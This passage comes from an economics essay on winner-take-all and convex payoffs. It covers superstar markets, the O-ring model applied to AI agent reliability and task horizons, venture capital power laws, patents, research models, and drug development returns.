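Some evidence supports Adler. In the Queen Elizabeth Piano Competition, the organizers assign the order of play at random, yet the order affects who does well, and those who do well have more successful careers. Part of their success must therefore come from luck, though they may still become better pianists than their rivals later on, because a good result brings more chances to perform. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records, but that sales varied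 less than voice quality, the opposite of what Rosen's theory predicts. However, harmonic quality may not be what fans of rock or folk music care about.

The best-known test of luck is the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website listened to 48 songs by little-known bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in these worlds, and the hits varied from one world to another. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

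Rosen and Adler therefore both seem to be partly right. Quality keeps a song out of the bottom group and gives it a better chance of becoming a hit, while luck and copying strongly affect which of the good songs wins. A record company in such a market would gain from improving its songs somewhat, but it might gain more from releasing more of them or from buying early publicity.

Stars can also be scarce because few people get a chance to show what they can do. Autor gives an example based on work by Marko Terviö, in which each film costs $4 million and nobody knows an actor's talent until the actor's first film comes out. If beginners can't pay for their own tryouts, studios keep every actor who turns out better than average, and the best actor earns $4 million a film. If beginners can pay $1.5 million for a first role, studios try out many more and keep only the top fifth. The films get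 better, while the best actor's pay falls to $1 million a film. Trying out a new AI model costs far less than making a film, so this kind of scarcity should matter less for AI.

### The pay of AI researchers

AI researchers also work in a superstar market. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the top researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as the average postdoctoral researcher in AI. These estimates are rough, and the figures for the very highest earners come from news reports.

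Epoch AI gives two conditions for such gaps, similar to Rosen's. One person's work must reach a large market, and it must be hard to make up for less skill by hiring more workers. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers, who serve one client at a time, is only 1.4. AI researchers meet the first condition because a single improvement to a model can reach all its users. They meet the second because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Epoch AI imagines a company with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A superstar designs them so that three produce useful insights, while a very good researcher gets two. Hiring another very good researcher doesn't help much, because she would find the same two.

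Other factors also raise pay. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, many of them manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning.

Epoch AI warns against reading a hundredfold gap in pay as a hundredfold gap in quality, and acknowledges that it has no good way to measure researcher quality. This matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. If the best researchers were a hundred times as productive as average ones, an AI that matched the best would speed up research much more than an AI that matched the average. If most of the pay gap is a superstar effect, the two AIs could speed up research by similar amounts.

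### When the star can be copied

Firms bid against each other for the best chief executive because only one of them can have her. If the best executive were an AI model, every firm could run a copy without outbidding the others. On Gabaix and Landier's figures, giving each of the 500 largest firms a copy of the best human chief executive for a year would add about $2.3 billion to their combined value. That is less than half of what the same figures imply those firms pay their chief executives. A model far better than any human executive could add much more, but we can't estimate how much from pay data.

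The owner of the best model could still earn a great deal. Adler discusses an example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot with two singers, one worth $2 to each listener and the other worth $1. If each singer can serve only one listener, they earn $2 and $1. Once copying is free, the better singer can serve both listeners, but she can't charge more than $1, because her rival would then undercut her. She still earns $2. With a billion listeners, however, the same advantage would earn her $1 billion. In general, the best seller can earn up to

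N × (V₁ − V₂)

where N is the number of customers and V₁ and V₂ are what the best and second-best products are worth to each of them.

If two products can be copied for free and are equally good, neither earns its seller anything. Adler points out that in Rosen's theory, a star with several equally talented rivals would be popular but poor. If both products improve by the same amount, the leader earns no more than before. Free copying therefore makes a seller's payoff depend on rank, even where buyers care only about quality. But unlike in a contest for a single contract, the payoff keeps rising when the leader is far ahead, because each extra dollar of value per customer lets the leader charge another dollar. A developer that stops just short of its best rival earns nothing in this model, so it has a strong reason to keep improving its product.

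Two things weaken that reason in practice. If people prefer the AI model their colleagues use, as Adler's theory suggests they might, the leader can keep its customers for a while after a rival catches up. Customers also differ in how much they gain from a better model. For someone who needs a simple tax return, V₁ − V₂ may be close to zero, so a cheaper model will do.

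## Long chains of tasks in which every step must succeed

A small advantage in skill can also be worth a lot because other people's work depends on it. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one type, rubber seals called O-rings, failed in cold weather. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) begins with that accident and presents a model of production in which a mistake at any step can spoil the whole product.

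### Kremer's model

Production takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's value that survives her step on average. A q of 0.95 may mean that she ruins one product in twenty, or that she takes 5 percent off the value of every product. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

Y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring a second mediocre chef.

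The multiplication also determines who works with whom. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and there are two workers with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.6. If the good workers share a firm, the firms' success rates are 0.81 and 0.36, a total of 1.17. If each firm has one of each, both rates are 0.54, a total of 1.08. In general, a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)², which is never negative. Replacing a 0.6 worker with a 0.9 one adds 0.27 to the success rate of a firm whose other worker is a 0.9, but only 0.18 if the other worker is a 0.6, so the first firm will outbid the second. Kremer thinks this may help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, though he accepts that there are other explanations.

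When everyone in a firm has the same quality q, the wage is w(q) = B × qⁿ, where n is the number of tasks and B is the wage at perfect quality (q = 1). If n is 10 and B is $100,000, a worker with a quality of 0.95 earns about $60,000 and one with a quality of 0.99 earns about $90,000, so a 4 percent increase in quality raises the wage by about 51 percent.

Small gains in quality matter more in longer chains. If every step becomes 0.1 percent better, output rises by 1 percent in a chain of 10 steps and by 10.5 percent in a chain of 100. Firms with long chains therefore pay more for reliable workers, and Kremer expects the most reliable workers to make the most complicated products, such as aircraft. But if a chain is too long for its workers, it will almost always fail even after a small improvement. When each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once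 in 23,000 attempts. The same 0.1 percent improvement nearly triples that rate, but only to about once in 8,500.

### One hundred steps

Consider a project that takes 100 steps and is worth $1 million if they all succeed and nothing otherwise.

| Reliability per step | Success of the whole project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | $366,000 |
| 99.5% | 61% | $606,000 |
| 99.9% | 90% | $905,000 |
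| 99.99% | 99% | $990,000 |

Whether this payoff is convex depends on how we measure performance. If we plot the chance of success against reliability per step, the curve steepens all the way to 100 percent. But engineers usually improve a process by removing a share of the remaining failures, so it is more natural to ask how much each halving of the failure rate adds. In a project of 100 steps, cutting the failure rate per step from 4 to 2 percent raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points. The next four halvings add 23, 24, 17 and 10 points. Measured this way, the curve is steepest when there is about one failure per attempt on average, and it flattens after that.

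By this measure, the payoff is convex while failures are common and bounded once they are rare. A satisficer that stops improving at 99 percent reliability per step loses 63 percent of a 100-step project's value, while one that stops at 99.99 percent loses only 1 percent. The buyer wants an agent that makes very few mistakes. She gains nothing if it also uses bizarre means or never stops, and she may lose a lot if those means add new ways to fail. An exception is work where one remaining fault can cost far more than the project is worth, as with a security flaw in widely used software.

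This ceiling applies only to a single project, and more reliable workers can take on longer ones. In Kremer's model, firms choose the number of tasks, weighing the greater value of a complicated product against its greater risk of failure. Suppose the value of flawless output per worker grows with the square root of the number of steps. Workers with 99 percent reliability then do best with about 50 steps, and workers with 99.9 percent do best with about 500. The second group produces 3.2 times as much value per worker. Greater reliability therefore keeps adding value as long as there are longer projects worth doing, which is a reason to want more dependable agents even though each project has a level of reliability that is good enough.

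### Why automation comes in bundles

When output depends on the qualities of tasks multiplied together, automating one task changes the value of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she spends the time she saves on the rest.

Suppose a job has three tasks and the worker has six hours. She can rush a task in two hours, with a quality of 0.7, or do it carefully in five, with a quality of 0.95. If she does all three, she has to rush them, and output is 0.7³ = 0.343. A machine can do any of the tasks with a quality of 0.65. If it takes over one task, she still has to rush the other two, and output falls to 0.319. If it takes over two, she can do the last one carefully, and output rises to 0.401. The firm should therefore automate two tasks rather than one or none, even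 though the machine is worse at each task than a worker in a hurry. As the machine's quality rises gradually, the firm automates nothing until it reaches about 0.60, and then automates two tasks at once.

The worker may also become more valuable. If the machine's quality reaches 0.9, an extra 0.01 of quality in her remaining task adds 0.0081 to output, compared with 0.0049 when she rushed through every task herself. Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise under partial automation for this reason.

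Gans and Goldfarb conclude that many forecasts of job losses overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other. These forecasts score each task in an occupation by whether AI could do it and then average the scores, so a job in which AI can do nine tasks out of ten looks 90 percent exposed. But if the tenth task is a bottleneck, the firm still needs someone to do it, and that person can now do it better. Gans (2026) adds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that once firms also redesign jobs around AI, the error from ignoring the redesign can go in either direction.

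Automated steps also tend to be consecutive. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model firms that let an AI do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last one. One of their examples is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches and analyzes data, drafts a report and presents it.

Suppose checking takes her ten minutes, and she has the AI start again whenever the result is wrong. If she spends eight minutes fetching the data herself and the AI gets both the analysis and the draft right 90 percent of the time, she spends about 11 minutes checking on average, for a total of 19. If the AI also fetches the data, which it does correctly 80 percent of the time, the whole run succeeds 72 percent of the time and she spends about 14 minutes checking. She should therefore hand over the data step, even though fetching the data herself would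 be faster than checking the AI's data separately, which would take 12.5 minutes on average.

If a report takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, a reviewer has to check almost three reports on average to find a good one. Raising each step to 99 percent cuts that to 1.1. Better AI may therefore change little for a while and then lead firms to reorganize a whole workflow.

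Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining a list of occupational tasks with Anthropic's records of how people use its AI. They found that AI tends to carry out consecutive steps, and that it does fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps are scattered through a job. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is also more likely to do the ones whose neighboring steps it already does. The study used an AI model to put each occupation's tasks in order, so some of the sequences may be wrong.

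### How reliable AI agents are over long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. It was about 110 minutes for the best models of early 2025.

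The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these results looked like an O-ring process. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. If T is its 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of almost four hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

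Later results fit this less well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The margins of error are wide, but the other models listed there also fall short of what a constant failure rate predicts. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton found that, for every model, the failure rate falls as a task continues. Hamilton's formula is

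P(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale and k = 1 would mean a constant failure rate. He estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so people's success rates fall off more slowly on very long tasks.

For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a k of 0.6 implies a 99 percent horizon of about 37 seconds. Under another curve that fits the data slightly better, the 99 percent horizon is about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 percent reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

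A falling failure rate might mean that agents notice their mistakes and recover, but the rate would also fall if agents found some tasks much harder than others. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If an agent fails early at the tasks it can't do, the longer tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it, even if it never corrects a mistake.

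Horizons have grown quickly since then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task the best models can manage doubles every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

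Ordinary jobs mix both kinds of work, which may be why agents seem less reliable there. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80 percent horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

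AI models still make mistakes even on very short tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged 86 percent. Small differences between models grew when every answer had to be right, as Kremer's model predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

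If all 16 tries were independent, a model with 97 percent accuracy would pass the stricter test only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. But across different questions, multiplying the probabilities gives a good estimate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 percent chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. Multiplying that probability across four variants gives 77.4 percent, close to the 80.5 percent that Kelly and colleagues measured.

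These figures probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because the test includes only questions that some model had already got wrong. People working alone and without tools also made mistakes, answering 91 percent of the original questions (one per group) correctly.

### Checks, retries and repair

The main objection to the O-ring model is that real organizations catch mistakes before they spoil the product. Suppose each step is 99 percent reliable, a checker finds nine out of ten mistakes, and the worker redoes the faulty steps. The failure rate per step then falls from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent, and the project with 100 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

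With the checker, undetected mistakes still compound, but the payoff curve flattens much sooner. Raising the agent's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 54 percentage points to the project's chance of success without the checker, but only 9 with it. A buyer with good checks therefore has less reason to pay for the best agent.

Kremer points out that backups can reverse his result about who works with whom. Suppose two planes each need a pilot and a backup who takes over if the pilot fails. With the four workers from the earlier example, putting the two best on one plane gives success rates of 0.99 and 0.84, or 1.83 in total. Putting one better and one weaker pilot on each plane gives 0.96 for both, or 1.92 in total.

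This arithmetic assumes that the backup doesn't make the same mistakes, but an AI backup often does. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, and the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was only 97.9 percent. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. A second AI is therefore a weaker backup than the multiplication suggests. A person may be a better one, since people did best on questions about pictures, which were the hardest for the models.

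Extra reasoning gives a model a chance to correct itself, which helps with some kinds of mistakes. On the stricter test, it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55 to 97.5 percent for math and other step-by-step problems, but only from 67 to 70 percent for questions about pictures.

Checks are also worth more at some points in a chain than at others. In one version of Kremer's model, workers discard a spoiled product as soon as they notice the mistake. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. If each of 100 steps costs $100, a mistake at the first step wastes $100 and a mistake at the last wastes $10,000, so the most reliable workers should do the last steps. A firm that uses several AI agents has the same reason to save its most reliable one for the end. It should also use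 that agent for any step that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, because a later check can't repair the damage.

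## Venture capital, patents and research: a few successes pay for all the failures

In a venture capital portfolio, one success can pay for all the failures. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them later for much more. Suppose it puts $1 million into each of 20 startups. Twelve fail and return nothing, seven return the $1 million, and one returns $50 million. The fund gets back $57 million for its $20 million. If the most successful company had failed too, the fund would have lost $13 million.

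A shareholder can't lose more than she invested, and she can refuse to invest more. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf describe venture funding as a series of experiments, in which investors pay for one stage, look at the result and decide whether to pay for the next. Suppose a fund can finish either of two products for $10 million. The first is certain to be worth $10 million, so finishing it earns nothing. The second has a 10 percent chance of being worth $100 million and is otherwise worthless, so its average value is also $10 million. If a $1 million prototype reveals the second product's value in advance, the fund can finish it only when it will be worth $100 million. The expected profit is then 0.1 × $90 million − $1 million = $8 million, all of it due to the variance in the product's value.

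### The best of many attempts

Suppose someone makes n independent attempts and only the best one counts. With a normal distribution, more attempts help less and less. With a Pareto distribution whose smallest outcome is 1, the chance that an attempt exceeds x is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. The best of n attempts tends to lie near the level that one attempt in n exceeds. Setting n × x^(−α) = 1 gives

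x = n^(1/α)

With an exponent of 1.5, ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the best result by 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6.

| Attempts | Normal: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Pareto, exponent 1.5: average best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 268 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1,243 |

Even in the Pareto column, ten times the spending buys less than ten times the result. When only the best attempt counts, spending on attempts has a convex payoff only if the Pareto exponent α is below 1. The same condition appears in Altman's argument for spending more on AI, with 1/α in place of b. A venture fund is in a better position because it keeps the proceeds of every success, so if it can find twice as many equally good startups, it doubles its expected proceeds.

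The exponent also determines how well diversification works. For most familiar distributions, a fund that makes four times as many investments halves the typical gap between its average result and the true average. If the exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite and the gap shrinks more slowly. Halving it takes 8 times as many investments with an exponent of 1.5, about 20 times as many with 1.3 and about 650 times as many with 1.12.

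When the exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite too, and the average return no longer settles as the portfolio grows. With an exponent of 0.7, a fund that makes ten times as many investments typically raises its average return 2.7-fold, because it has more chances at a giant success. However many investments it makes, its total return is on average only 3.3 times its largest single return. No company can be worth more than the world economy, so the true mean is finite, but a fund could operate for decades without estimating it well.

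### What startups have been worth

*Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of startup outcomes, covers 157,669 American startups from 1987 to 2025. Of the companies that had been sold, gone public or shut down, only 31 percent had any value at exit. Among the 19,830 with a known positive value, the median was $40 million and the mean $283 million, and the top 1 percent made up 43 percent of the total value.

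Above $1 billion, these values roughly follow a power law, but the exponent depends on how one fits it. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gives 1.12. Fitting a straight line to a chart of rank against value, both on logarithmic scales, gives 1.2. This small difference changes the implied average value of exits above $1 billion from $9.3 billion to $6 billion. With the lower exponent, almost a third of the average comes from exits above $10 trillion, a size no exit has ever reached.

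A single company can change such averages substantially. Two exits, xAI and Wiz, made up 81.2 percent of American venture exit value in the first quarter of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA quarterly report, 2026). SpaceX then went public at $1.7 trillion, 17 times the valuation of the next-largest American venture-backed technology company to go public (GamesBeat, *SpaceX drives VC exits and IPO value to all-time record*, 2026). Adding SpaceX to Azevedo and colleagues' 38 years of data would raise the mean exit value by about 30 percent, to roughly $369 million.

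SpaceX is also good evidence that exit values follow a power law rather than a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 would produce a $1.7 trillion company in about a fifth of samples of this size, while a log-normal distribution with the same median and mean as the exit data would do so in fewer than one in a thousand.

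*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) made a similar comparison with 1,808 early investments on AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. The log-normal curve fitted returns well up to about ten times the money invested, but it implied that a return as large as the best one, more than 100 times, was virtually impossible. Othman reports an exponent of 2.3, but his convention adds 1 to the tail exponent, so the comparable figure is about 1.3. Many of the returns were estimated from a company's latest funding round because the investors had not yet sold their shares.

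The exponent may also fall as investments age. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019), startups grow fastest soon after their first funding and then slow down. The earliest investors in a winner therefore get the fastest growth and the most time for it to compound. Othman told Kauffman Fellows, which trains venture investors, that an infinite mean appears only after seed investments, the earliest kind, have had some time to grow. Studies that measure the same companies at different ages could therefore report different exponents.

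Leaving failed companies out of the data can distort estimates even more. An influential study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) implied that startup founders could expect about $2.4 million for each year of work, on top of their salaries. Azevedo and colleagues estimate $350,095, or $708,258 for companies founded in the earlier study's period, and attribute much of the gap to older databases that omitted unsuccessful companies.

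Variance is worth much less to someone who has only one attempt, such as a founder. In the newer data, 88 percent of founders receive nothing when their company exits. A moderately risk-averse person on a typical salary would give up only about $28,000 a year in wages for a founder's chance at a large payout, although its expected value is more than twelve times that amount.

### What investors earn

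Venture funds can spread their money, but buying into convex payoffs doesn't guarantee a high return. If investors know that a startup might become the next SpaceX, they bid up the price of its shares. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) pools 2,836 American venture funds. Over the 25 years to March 2026, they earned 9.0 percent a year after fees, while the same money invested in the NASDAQ stock index on the same dates would have earned 12.1 percent. Over 20 years, both earned 13.0 percent a year. Over the last decade, venture funds earned 16.0 percent a year, compared with 9.9 percent for an index of smaller listed companies.

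These pooled figures include the best funds, which most investors do not own. In *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026), the median AngelList fund started in 2021 was worth 1.12 times what its investors had paid in by July 2026. The median 2017 fund had a much higher value on paper but had paid out only 34 cents per dollar paid in. The US National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026) counts 992 private companies with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion, but only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026. Many of the highest returns are therefore still estimates.

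### Patents

The value of patents is similarly unequal. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) compared eight sets of data on inventions and startups, including German and American patents. The top tenth accounted for 48 to 93 percent of the total value, depending on the set. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should not judge a research program by how many of its projects fail, and that even a large portfolio of projects carries a lot of risk.

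Estimates of how heavy the tail is differ widely. Harhoff, Scherer and Katrin Vopel found that a log-normal distribution fitted the values of German patents better than a Pareto did. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2007) looked only at the upper tails of several datasets and got exponents of around 0.7 for financial returns but 3 to 5 for citations. The exponent for returns implies that the average value of a patent might not exist, whereas those for citations imply that even the variance is finite. A patent's financial value depends on the size of its market as well as the quality of the idea, just as a performer's income in Rosen's model depends on market size as well as talent.

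Leonid Kogan and colleagues (2017) valued nearly two million American patents by how much the owner's share price rose when the patent office announced the grant. The average value was about $10 million in 1982 dollars, and the median was about $3 million. This method probably understates how unequal patents' values are, because when a company received several patents on one day, the researchers divided the gain equally among them. They also found companies tend to shrink when their competitors produce valuable patents, so part of a patent's value to its owner comes at rivals' expense.

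### Research as a series of draws

Some economists model the progress of a whole economy as the best of many attempts. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each new idea is a draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, and producers use the best one found so far. The nth idea has a 1/n chance of being the best yet, so the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each doubling of the number of ideas produces, on average, about 0.7 new bests, so a steady rate of improvements takes exponentially more research over time. Kortum wanted to explain why the number of researchers had grown so much while patenting and productivity growth had not.

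How much each record improves on the last depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas. With a Pareto distribution, productivity is proportional to n^(1/α), where n is the total number of ideas and α is the Pareto exponent. If α is 2 and n grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. With a normal distribution, the same growth in n would bring smaller and smaller improvements. Steady growth in Kortum's model therefore requires a heavy tail.

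Charles Jones removed that requirement in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). He treats ideas as combinations of ingredients. N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes, so 10 give about a thousand and 40 give about a trillion. If recipe values follow an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail than a Pareto distribution, the best of 2^N recipes is worth roughly 0.69 × N times the average. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does the value of the best recipe. Even with a normal distribution, that value would still grow by about 1 percent a year.

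The best recipe is hard to find because there are too many to test. A laboratory that tested a million recipes a second would need more than 36,000 years to get through the combinations of 60 ingredients. Researchers use theory and experience to rule out nearly all of them without testing, so a better sense of what to try could be worth more than a faster laboratory. In both models, research keeps benefiting society, but neither implies that each additional researcher adds more than the one before. With Kortum's exponent of 2, doubling the number of ideas raises productivity by only 41 percent.

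### Coming second in science

Scientists often describe research as a race in which the first to publish gets all the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this in *Scooped!*, using the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. Because teams usually deposit a structure before it becomes public, Hill and Stein could find cases in which two teams had solved the same structure before either could see the other's result.

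The team that came second was only slightly less likely to publish. Its paper was 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about a fifth fewer citations. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets about 80, a gap of 20. If the winner took all 180, the gap would be 180. Hill and Stein found a smaller penalty than the biologists they surveyed had expected.

The comparison leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, who may have lost more. A second protein structure is also a useful check on the first, but a second proof of a theorem may not be. Patents are much closer to winner-take-all, since an inventor who files a week after a rival usually can't patent the same invention. Still, the results suggest that the reward for priority is smaller than scientists believe. That belief may lower the quality of research. In a second study of the same database,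 Hill and Stein found that teams finish the most promising projects faster but do them less well, apparently because they fear competitors.

### Skill and the number of attempts

An investor can improve the odds of an extreme success by choosing better startups or by investing in more of them. How many extra investments it takes to match a given advantage in skill depends on how quickly the probability of larger outcomes falls. If outcomes are normally distributed, raising the average by half a standard deviation makes a result 3 standard deviations above the old average 4.6 times as likely, and matching that without the higher average would take 4.6 times as many investments. If outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.12, an investor whose every outcome is 50 percent larger reaches any given extreme only about 57 percent more often, so an investor with no special skill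 could match her by making about 57 percent more investments.

Success in venture capital is concentrated. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, traced the careers of people at American venture firms from 1996 to 2025. Of those who had made at least one investment, only 38 percent ever had a success. The top 1 percent, about 120 people, made 57 percent of all net profits, and the top 5 percent made about 90 percent.

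Luck alone could produce much of this. The study's figures imply that about 15 percent of investments succeed, so someone who makes three has a 39 percent chance of at least one success. If 12,000 equally skilled investors each drew one outcome from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.12, the top 1 percent would typically hold more than 40 percent of the total.

Repeated success is better evidence of skill. Jackson and Strebulaev found that an investor with five earlier successes has about a 22 percent chance of success with the next investment, compared with the average of 15 percent, though even these investors fail more than three times out of four. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?*, followed investors who changed firms and estimated that the individual partner matters two to five times as much as the firm. Karlsen, Kisseleva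 and colleagues also found lasting differences among angel investors, who put their own money into startups. The better ones knew more about the industry and the startup.

Part of what looks like skill is access to good deals. Forbes publishes an annual Midas List of the 100 best venture investors. Jackson and Strebulaev compared people who barely made the list with people who barely missed it. In the next few years, those on the list had about 10 percent more success relative to the average. The gain came from new investments, not from companies they already owned, which suggests that promising startups prefer famous investors. An unknown investor, or an unknown AI, may be unable to invest in the startups it correctly identifies as the best.

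Investors are much better at avoiding bad startups than at recognizing extraordinary ones. In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) studied more than 8,000 startups that one venture firm considered. The startups the firm chose did better than those it rejected, but only 13 percent of the chosen startups later raised more than $25 million. The firm's ratings of founding teams predicted which startups would raise their first $1 million but not which would become large successes. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report a correlation of only 0.1 between one successful fund's initial ratings and its eventual returns. Just 8 percent of that fund's investments produced about 55 percent of its gross returns.

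Investors who can't tell which startup will become a giant should probably invest in more startups. Othman found that equal investments in all 1,808 AngelList deals would have beaten 74 percent of random ten-deal portfolios after fees. Real investors don't choose at random, but in his earlier simulations fewer than 10 percent of seed investors beat the whole market over ten years, even when they had some skill. Koh and Othman found in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* that each additional company in a portfolio was associated with a median annual return about 0.09 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and investors who see more good deals may make more investments.

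An AI agent running a venture fund could settle for "good enough" when it buys or when it sells. While predictions remain this poor, it would lose little by accepting every credible startup instead of searching for the best, but it would lose far more by selling too soon. If exits above $1 billion follow a power law with an exponent of 1.12, up to a ceiling of $10 trillion, an agent that sold every company on reaching $10 billion would give up about 54 percent of the expected value of those exits. To avoid that loss, it only has to keep the shares, which takes no extra search and no unusual means.

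## Drug discovery: valuable winners and imperfect tests

Drug companies also depend on a few large successes, but they must choose candidates using tests that only partly predict what will happen in patients. Researchers screen many compounds in the laboratory and try the most promising ones in animals. Phase 1 trials then check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials test the drug in 300 to 3,000. About 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase 3, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Only about 6 percent of drugs that enter trials therefore pass all three phases. Like a venture fund, a drug company can stop investing after any stage.

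### A few drugs bring in most of the money

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) analyzes the late-stage drugs of 20 large companies, counting a drug once for each disease it might treat. Just 54 expected blockbusters, about 9 percent of the total, account for around 70 percent of forecast peak sales after an adjustment for the risk of failure. On average, each of them should sell about 24 times as much as each of the others. (Deloitte defines a blockbuster as having peak sales above $1 billion a year. It also counts 108 of them without explaining the difference, though the adjustment for risk may be the reason.)

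More than half of the forecasts are for peak sales below $250 million a year. Developing a drug costs an average of $2.67 billion, including the cost of failures, so a drug with peak sales of $250 million a year would need more than ten years at that level to bring in as much revenue.

Deloitte expects the companies to earn an average return of 7.0 percent a year on their late-stage drugs. Without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the class that includes Ozempic, the figure is 2.9 percent. The median company's return is 4.0 percent, and at least three-quarters of the companies are below the average.

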